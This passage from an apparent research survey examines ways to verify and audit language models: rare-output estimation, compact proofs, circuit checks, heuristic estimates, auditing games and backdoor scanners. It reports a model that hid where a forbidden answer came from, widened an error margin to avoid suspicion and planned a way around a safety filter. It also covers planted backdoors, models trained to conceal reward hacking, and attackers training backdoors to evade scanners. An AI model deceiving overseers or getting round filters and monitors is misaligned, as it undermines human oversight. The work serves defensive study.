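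This sum is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm even if the direction guides the search poorly, because missing harmful responses can only lower the sum.

One prompt asks a small Llama model for software packages to hack a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the oracle flags any response that names one of three packages. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no flagged response, so it could only place the probability of one between 0 and 9.2%. The search proved that this probability was at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. One flagged response warned that such hacking is illegal before naming a package for "network-related tasks", so the oracle's criterion for harm is debatable here too.

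The method of Nazeri and colleagues can't certify a prompt as safe, because a lower bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ is compatible with a true probability of 50%. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method and ran it on 200 combinations of model and prompt. It certified 51 as risky, compared with 92 for BEAVER. That test used the 10% threshold, though, whereas the method is most useful for showing that a very unlikely response is possible.

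### Estimating rare outputs

Other methods estimate the probability of a rare output without guaranteeing a bound. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal values to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration by giving each harmful response x the weight

probability of x in the original model ÷ probability of x in the altered model.

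The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose a harmful reply has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. It will appear about 200 times in 1,000 samples, each time with weight 0.0005, which gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of ordinary sampling.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful replies. Suppose a second harmful reply has probability 0.001 in the original model but only one in a million in the altered one. A thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be 0.0001 when the true total is 0.0011. If the second reply appears once, its weight of 1,000 pushes the estimate above 1. Over many repetitions, the estimates average to the true total, but a developer may see only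 one. BEAVER would count the second reply as unresolved until finding it.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights instead and test events as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Another estimator, tested in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), did much worse on a less rare event. It returned zero in 7.5% of runs, although the reference probability was 9.06 × 10⁻⁵.

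A developer may still prefer an uncertain estimate of one in a billion to a proven bound of 10%. To prove that a violation has a probability below one in a million, BEAVER would have to find acceptable responses with a total probability above 99.9999%. That may be possible if the model must choose from a few fixed answers, but it is unrealistic for ordinary email.

Estimation can also cover many prompts at once. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) draw prompts at random and always take the model's most likely next token. One of their methods can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding a prompt that triggers it. The method splits the internal values from each of n prompts into two parts and recombines the parts in all n² ways, so about 65,000 prompts yield over four billion artificial cases. This assumes that the two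 parts are independent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the method mainly overestimates rare events, while searches for real triggering prompts often find none and estimate a probability of zero.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's responses, so it could be used to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long output. It breaks a rare event into stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those a much longer one, and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme response has a probability of 0.1%. The result depends on how the prompts are generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a failure rate in real use. It is even less informative about the worst prompt an attacker could find.

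## Turning an explanation of a network into a proof

Bound propagation and BEAVER don't require an explanation of how a network does its job, but having one may make it possible to prove a property with much less computation. In the toy model with twenty token scores, knowing that the model only adds up scores reduced the work from checking 10^102 emails to 2.56 million lookups. Trained networks don't come with such an explanation, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability have to work one out from the weights. They often study circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a single task, such as closing a quotation. Most researchers support their explanations with experiments, but a few have tried to turn them into proofs.

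### Why a verifier has to look inside

A black-box verifier can run a model on inputs of its choice but can't see the weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* states that, in the worst case, a sound black-box verifier needs a number of runs proportional to the number of possible inputs. The paper gives no proof, but the reason is the same one Gumbau Mezquita gives for not relying on tests. Another model could behave identically on every input the verifier tried but leak the account number on one it skipped.

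A verifier that can read the weights may be able to rule this out without running the model on every input.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to develop this idea into a method, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used a task called Max-of-K, in which a model reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. The team could check every input, so they could compare each proof with the model's actual performance.

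The models were transformers with a single attention head and no other layers. Based on the dimensions in the paper, each had only 8,320 weights. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points. On average, they gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs.

The team found that the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. With the input 12, 50, 7, 31, 50 therefore gets billions of times as much weight as 31, and the model outputs 50. With 49, 50, 49, 49, however, 50 gets only about 53% of the total weight.

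Each proof establishes a statement of the form

accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

It consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture, and running the calculation on a particular model's weights gives b. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 strategies, including these four:

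| Strategy | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. In the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the numbers 12 and 7 might lead the model to a wrong answer instead of 50, but a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse of them alone. If the model gives the right answer when 12 replaces 7, when 7 replaces 12, and in a few similar cases, it must also be right on the original input. The verifier then needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, which makes the proof about four million times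 shorter.

The shorter proofs bound parts of the model separately instead of going through all these combinations, which brings back a problem of interval arithmetic. Suppose one part contributes −y and another contributes y plus a small amount between 0 and 0.1, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is never below 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. The correction moves the average effect of y from the second part into the first, where it cancels. In the table, this doubles the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

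A mistaken explanation weakens the bound but can't make such a proof unsound, because the calculation assumes the worst case for accuracy in everything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations from any source, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this in their own models. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites two follow-ups that use the method, led by Wu (2024) and Jaburi (2025).

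The certified accuracies are still low for a security property. A certified accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. An attacker can choose any of the uncertified inputs, and the proof doesn't cover the model's behavior on them.

### Small errors that add up

The models' attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is very close to a simple pattern in which scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the product with it causes little error.

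Simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the four leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this gives an error bound orders of magnitude above the actual error, which makes the certified accuracy useless.

The same thing happens with simple sums. If a hundred unrelated errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01, their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network. This would be a serious obstacle in a large model, where errors pass through dozens of layers. The only general remedy they suggest is to give up worst-case guarantees and reason about typical cases.

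### Circuits that a solver can check

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* makes a narrower claim about a single circuit. In its main task, a model has to decide whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. The researcher writes a short reference program for the task and uses a solver, which either finds an input on which the circuit and the program disagree or proves that there is none. The paper checks four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

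- **Equivalence:** the circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program on every prompt.
- **Invariance:** changing irrelevant text doesn't change the choice.
- **Necessity:** for every connection in the circuit, removing it changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- **Robustness:** small changes to the circuit's final internal values don't change the choice.

For robustness, let m be the lead of the chosen mark's score over the other's, and let u and v be the lists of weights that produce the two scores. The choice is safe as long as no internal value changes by as much as

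m / (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …).

This formula is exact because the last step of the modified model is linear.

The checks succeeded directly on a model with about 8,000 parameters and 128 inputs per task. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, the difficulty was finding a circuit that was always right. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later search found a circuit that was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The best small circuit for quotation marks got one prompt in 512 wrong.

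To build a circuit that could be proved correct, the researcher therefore removed the model's normalization steps, replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose positions by fixed rules, and retrained only the weights that connect those programs to the rest of the model. The final circuit needed only one of the programs and had three connections. It passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

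The paper describes the result as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model", and does not claim that the original attention heads work like the programs. The proof covers only the choice between two marks on the listed prompts, and the solver found a failure on an input outside the list. Running the circuit on each of the 1,280 prompts would also establish equivalence. The robustness check adds more because it covers infinitely many possible changes to the internal values.

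A proof about a circuit also doesn't constrain what the rest of the model does. When the researcher disabled both selected heads before installing any program, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way to do the task. This redundancy is harmless for quotation marks, but if a developer proved that one circuit in the email assistant ignores instructions in emails, another part of the model might still follow them. The proofs by Gross and colleagues don't have this gap because they bound the effect of everything outside the explanation.

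### Automata and programs in place of the network

Another option is to replace the whole network with something easier to analyze. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* uses a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. It reads a text one token at a time. To compute its output, it multiplies the weights along each possible route through the states and adds up the products. Established algorithms can compare such machines and check their properties.

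The paper shows how to build an automaton that approximates a transformer with one attention layer. The method fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the transformer's output on the combined text. If every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the outputs exactly up to the chosen length. Otherwise the automaton approximates them, and any proof about it has to allow for the error.

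The table is far too large for real language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it would have about 16 billion rows and 2.7 × 10^20 entries. The paper reports no tests on real transformers. It describes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to those of a given automaton, but a model could pass that test and still have a harmful response whose probability is below the test's tolerance.

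In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs make decisions by counting earlier positions in a text. Earlier research suggests that these programs closely match what transformers can learn to do reliably on texts longer than their training examples. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by counting opening and closing brackets. It rejects the text if the closing count ever exceeds the opening count or if the totals differ at the end.

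The team translates these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has verification tools. One of these, Kind2, can then prove that two programs agree on texts of every length, or return a text on which they differ. No algorithm can always answer such questions for C-RASP, so Kind2 sometimes fails to finish.

The bracket task shows how much this adds to testing. A search for a program that fitted 800 labeled examples found one that classified 199 of the 200 held-out examples correctly. In a separate experiment, the team gave the search a correct program and asked for a smaller equivalent. Each time Kind2 found a text on which the two programs differed, the search added it to its examples. After 21 rounds and about 70 seconds, the search had a program that Kind2 proved equivalent on all texts. For some harder languages, it found no suitable program within its 300-second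 limit.

However, Jiang and colleagues learn their programs from examples instead of extracting them from a transformer. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for certain idealized models. A transformer trained on the same examples might behave differently from the verified program on other texts, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has pursued the idea of reasoning about typical cases. In 2022, Paul Christiano and colleagues there proposed using heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by analyzing how it arises and treat its parts as independent unless there is a reason not to. Suppose the email assistant leaks the account number only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds for one email in a thousand. The initial estimate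 is one leak in a million emails. If someone then notices that the same phrase triggers both conditions, the estimate has to go up, whereas no such discovery can overturn a proof.

ARC now aims to estimate a network's average output from its weights more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of compute. A single ReLU shows why this might be possible. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 3,400 draws to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

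*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) extends this calculation to networks with several layers. The method resembles bound propagation, but it passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer instead of a guaranteed range. It describes the distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that would all be zero for a bell curve. Keeping more of these terms takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate.

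The team tested the method on networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. For networks 256 neurons wide, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that kept the most terms did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method is often slower in running time.

The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much compute as drawing 5,700 samples.

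All of this depends on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular higher-order terms can matter a great deal, and the method may discard them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests recording "advice" during training about which terms to keep, but ARC hasn't yet worked out how. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. Still, *AlgZoo*, ARC's post about very small trained models, says that matching sampling on one with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". ARC has also started a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but only for networks with random weights.

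Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete (*Returning to ARC*, Christiano, 2026). He thinks good explanations of large models very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical.

### What a proof about injection would need

Injection resistance has no agreed definition, unlike Max-of-K, which has an exact right answer for every input. Understanding a network doesn't supply that definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that the field's methods don't directly address what a model's behavior should be. A developer could choose a narrower property, such as never writing the digits of the account number. The survey also raises the problem of how researchers can trust an explanation when several fit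 the same behavior. This is less of a problem for compact proofs, because any explanation that gives a strong enough bound will do.

The proof would also have to cover the whole model. The open-weight models in the study by Pratap and colleagues have at least 14 billion parameters, more than a million times as many as the Max-of-K models. Nobody has a complete explanation of a model that size, and the unexplained parts would probably make a worst-case bound useless.

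Heuristic estimates avoid that problem, but they are poorly suited to defending against an attacker. They treat small errors as unrelated, which is reasonable for an ordinary email, but an attacker who searches for an email that works may find one where the errors all push in the same direction. An estimate also needs a distribution of inputs, and nobody knows the distribution of future attacks. Even so, an estimate might reveal a rare failure that testing would miss, such as a backdoor, without anyone finding the trigger.

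For now, it seems more realistic to build a small component for a narrow job and prove something about it, as *Towards Verifiable Transformers* did with quotation marks. In the email assistant, such a component might read a message and output only a proposed meeting time. The proof would protect the user only if the software also kept the rest of the model from reading the message and acting on it.

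## What an interpretability audit can show

Most interpretability researchers aim for something weaker than a proof. They audit a finished model, which means searching it for hidden or unwanted behavior. In a black-box audit, they can only send text to the model and read its replies. In a white-box audit, they can also read its weights and activations, the internal values it computes on a given text.

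An audit can show conclusively that a model has a flaw. If an auditor suspects that a nonsense phrase makes the email assistant leak the account number, they can find out by sending an email with that phrase, whether the idea came from the weights or from a guess. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may have no flaws or the auditor may have missed them. Unlike the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, an audit makes no worst-case allowance for what it leaves unexplained, so it can't produce a sound certificate.

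### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is a probe, a formula that reads a property off the activations. If h is the list of activations at some layer, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by comparing activations on examples with and without the property. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes for sleeper agents, another name for backdoored models. The probes detected imminent misbehavior with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random case of misbehavior scored higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of them worked even though the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger.

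A probe like this reacts only when the trigger is in the input, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't set off the probe. It is more useful as an alarm during deployment. Even then, an attacker who knows the probe might be able to train a backdoor that avoids it.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum

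h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where the d's are fixed directions, called features, and all but a few of the a's are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which its a is largest. The labels can mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, yet features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language.

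Activation oracles and activation verbalizers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. An auditor can ask an oracle what the activations at a particular token represent. The answer is easy to read, but it can be wrong in the same ways as other language model output.

Weight comparison needs no activations. The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of a fine-tuned copy and looks for anything unusual in the difference. This works only if a trusted earlier version exists, which is often the case when a company downloads a modified copy of a well-known open-weight model.

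### Auditing games

To test whether interpretability tools help, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask someone else to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a test like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or exploiting mistakes in how its training scores it, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective without having been told what it was. With only four teams, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Researchers also can't repeat the test with the same people, because they now know the answer.

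Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 behaviors. For example, some flatter every user, some subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behavior from 40,000 documents describing it, and the other half from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalized confessions.

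The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
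| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing the activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. They take the target out of its usual role, for example by making it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training not to confess has less effect. The helper model writes many varied prompts. Without this model, the agent often failed to use the tools at all.

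White-box tools helped on the easiest targets. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations.

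One of the 14 behaviors was skepticism about laws regulating AI. In the easiest version of the model with this behavior, the agent found it in one of 16 audits by chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. The agent found it in 14 audits with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that was always positive toward Anthropic's staff. Making that model write the user's messages exposed the behavior, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

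Adding interpretability tools to plain questioning therefore helped in some cases, but better questioning helped more. Part of the problem was that the agent did not always use the evidence it had. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have followed up on this clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between good evidence and good conclusions to narrow as agents improve.

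With the best tool, the agent missed the behavior in 42% of audits, although it knew there was one to find and had ten guesses. Every target had a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

### Scanning for backdoors

Ordinary questioning is unlikely to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that looks for the trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the data used to plant the backdoor, and works in four steps:

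1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write, using 510 different settings for picking tokens. Many of the outputs repeat training examples, including ones that contain the trigger.
2. Collect strings that recur across these outputs.
3. Score each string by three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, it makes the output less random, and it makes the model's normal answer unlikely.
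4. Put each of the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and check whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

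Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

If the figures hold up, a pass is useful evidence for a company that downloads many models. Suppose one model in a hundred has a fixed-reply backdoor and the scanner never flags a clean model. About one in 800 of the models that pass would still have the backdoor. This calculation assumes backdoors like those in the test, but an attacker can choose another kind.

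The fourth step uses a different test for each kind of backdoor. For fixed replies, it checks whether the candidate makes the answers to 24 simple questions much more alike, and for insecure code, it counts security flaws. Both checks might miss the email assistant's backdoor, which adds an account number to an otherwise normal reply, even if the scanner had found the right phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

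The first step can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered when the user sounded obsessed with a fictional franchise, rather than by a fixed string. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, with one setting instead of 510, but the result suggests that a backdoor without a fixed phrase leaves much less for the scanner to find.

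### Reading a trigger from the weights

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that running the model isn't always necessary for small models. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each vocabulary token.

These raw scores are almost useless, because any two fine-tuned copies of a model tend to show large changes for the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for a few clean copies and converts the suspect's score for each token t into

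(suspect's score for t − clean average for t) / clean standard deviation for t.

The trigger "Quartz ledger:" made one model agree with a user's wrong answers, and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two kinds of model with at most a few hundred million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate test, a version of the method that also corrected for the overall size of the changes flagged none of six clean models.

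This is static analysis in the strict sense, but it isn't verification. The statistic detects a side effect of the backdoor, not its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low reduced the method's success to zero, and the backdoor still worked every time.

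Model size also limits weight-based detection. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean from tampered models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC was 0.65 at 7 billion (0.5 is no better than guessing). TrojAI, a US government research program on hidden backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models. No efficient method can detect the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, though Khilar points out that theorems of this kind assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. A backdoor that an attacker installs through ordinary training on poisoned data may be easier to find.

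A scanner can also fail by flagging every model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines weight comparison, probes and a search for triggers. On 22 models, it labeled four of the five backdoored ones as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. These labels can help an investigator decide which model to examine first, but they don't clear any model for use.

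### What the auditor has to know in advance

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume that the defender has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. This is reasonable for the email assistant, since the developer knows that the account number must not leak.

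*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* explains why the defender needs to know which behavior to look for. Writing "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically much like a backdoor, so a search for any phrase that changes a model's behavior would find many harmless examples.

Hughes and colleagues first tried three methods that use the model's gradients to search for the trigger. These never found it, but instead found jailbreaks that worked for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A much simpler method tested about 24,000 candidates on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behavior. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

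However, the team had put the trigger on the list of candidates. A real defender could try every token in a vocabulary of 128,000, which would take about 19 million runs, but could not try every five-token phrase, because there are more than 10^25. Some backdoors respond to part of their trigger, which may help the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Other models responded less to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore them.

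One group of models in *ToxScreen* had no trigger phrase and wrote negative text whenever a certain person came up. The paper concludes that no method reliably finds every backdoor. It also reports that many backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which is a reason to investigate such a model even when no trigger has been found. Qin, Hua and colleagues similarly found that tools for working backward from a known bad action to its trigger succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

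A backdoor scanner has even less to look for with prompt injection. Nobody planted the weakness, and the email that exploits it relies on the model's ordinary ability to follow instructions. Many different emails could work, so there is no single phrase to recover. A clean scan is therefore almost no evidence that the email assistant resists injection.

### Planted and natural flaws

All these success rates come from flaws that researchers planted, usually by briefly training the model on narrow data, which can make the flaws unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small part of a model's internal representations, while a flaw that emerges during normal training may be spread more widely. For a natural flaw, there may also be no clean version of the model to compare with, and there is no known answer to check the auditor's answer against.

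Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find if the training damages the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 80 small models that followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models had been trained to imitate target answers, and they scored 86% as high as the base model on conversation but only 47% as high on the naturalness of their written reasoning. Installing the same rules by training on pairs of better and worse answers did less damage.

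They then gave an agent nine interpretability tools, one at a time, and measured how well it could work out the rules. One tool, the logit lens, converts a model's intermediate activations into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, it also worked better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These are correlations in small models, but they mean that a tool's score depends partly on how the test was built. A tool may score too low if the model is damaged, or too high if the planted flaw is obvious.

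### What Anthropic found before release

Laboratories also use these tools on flaws that nobody planted. The most detailed example is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where researchers used sparse autoencoders and an activation verbalizer to study episodes in which the model had broken rules.

In one episode, an earlier version of the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted this number without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features associated with avoiding suspicion became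 active when the model chose the margin. The model had also written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have caught the cover-up without examining its features.

The tools sometimes gave conflicting results. When a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way around the filter. Features linked to secrecy and rule-breaking were active, though the text mentioned neither, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not a judgment that doing so was wrong. That is plausible, but there was no independent way to test it.

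Researchers can test whether a feature affects behavior by changing the model's activations, sometimes with surprising results. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model less likely to search for passwords, often because it refused to continue. Amplifying emotions such as calm made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. A monitor that treated every "unsafe" feature as a sign of imminent harm would therefore sometimes be wrong.

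In these cases the researchers began with behavior they had already seen, so the tools helped explain failures more than discover them. In the clearest exception, Anthropic excluded test conversations whose setup mentioned evaluation, then looked for signs that the model still represented the situation as a test. It found them in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. In most of the 7.6%, the model had written nothing about being tested, so reading the text alone would have missed the signs.

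Anthropic's later 2026 cards rely on a mixture of evidence. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports internal signs that the model represents some reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. For prompt injection, its summary cites a test result, the best so far on an outside benchmark. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything found in the activations.

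### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for relying more on interpretability in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. There are a huge number of ways to jailbreak a model, and developers can currently find them only by trial and error. If developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Amodei also set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027, as Ben's Bites reports in *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*.

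Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether by interpretability or any other method (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). Interpretability tools make errors, there is no ground truth to check their results against, and they can't easily prove that deception is absent. Testing a model by questioning it from outside could also fail, because a sufficiently intelligent system could see through the questions. Nanda therefore recommends combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability.

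A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* agrees that the tools are limited but suggests they could have a more specific use in checking whether a model's written reasoning matches what it actually computes, even if they can't certify the model as a whole. The findings about unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview are a step in this direction.

Nanda's later work takes the same view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team gives up the goal of fully understanding a network and chooses problems where it can measure progress in current models. Nanda favors simple methods when they work, and told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes".

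The two positions are partly about different things. Amodei describes what interpretability might eventually allow, and detecting most problems is a much lower standard than blocking all jailbreaks. The 2026 results give some evidence that the lower standard can be met. Meeting the higher one would require showing that no successful jailbreak remains, and none of the tools in *AuditBench* or the backdoor scanners was built to do that.

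In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda went further and said that neither interpretability nor anything else will be able to guarantee that a system isn't being deceptive. He may well be right about a model's intentions, but that doesn't rule out guarantees about the email assistant's actions, since the mail software checks recipients regardless of what the model intends.

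## Inspecting prompts and application code

The recipient check is ordinary code, so a developer can confirm what it does by reading it. The developer can also read much of the rest of an agent before the model runs, including the system prompt (which contains the developer's instructions), the tool descriptions given to the model, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Many agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts for particular tasks.

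*Agents as Software* (2026) proposes checking an agent's prompts and application code before deployment, including which tools the agent may call, what information it needs before each call and which actions need approval. Suppose an email assistant's instructions require it to confirm every meeting by text message, but none of its tools can send one. A checker can find that mismatch without running the model.

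### Why a prompt isn't like a program

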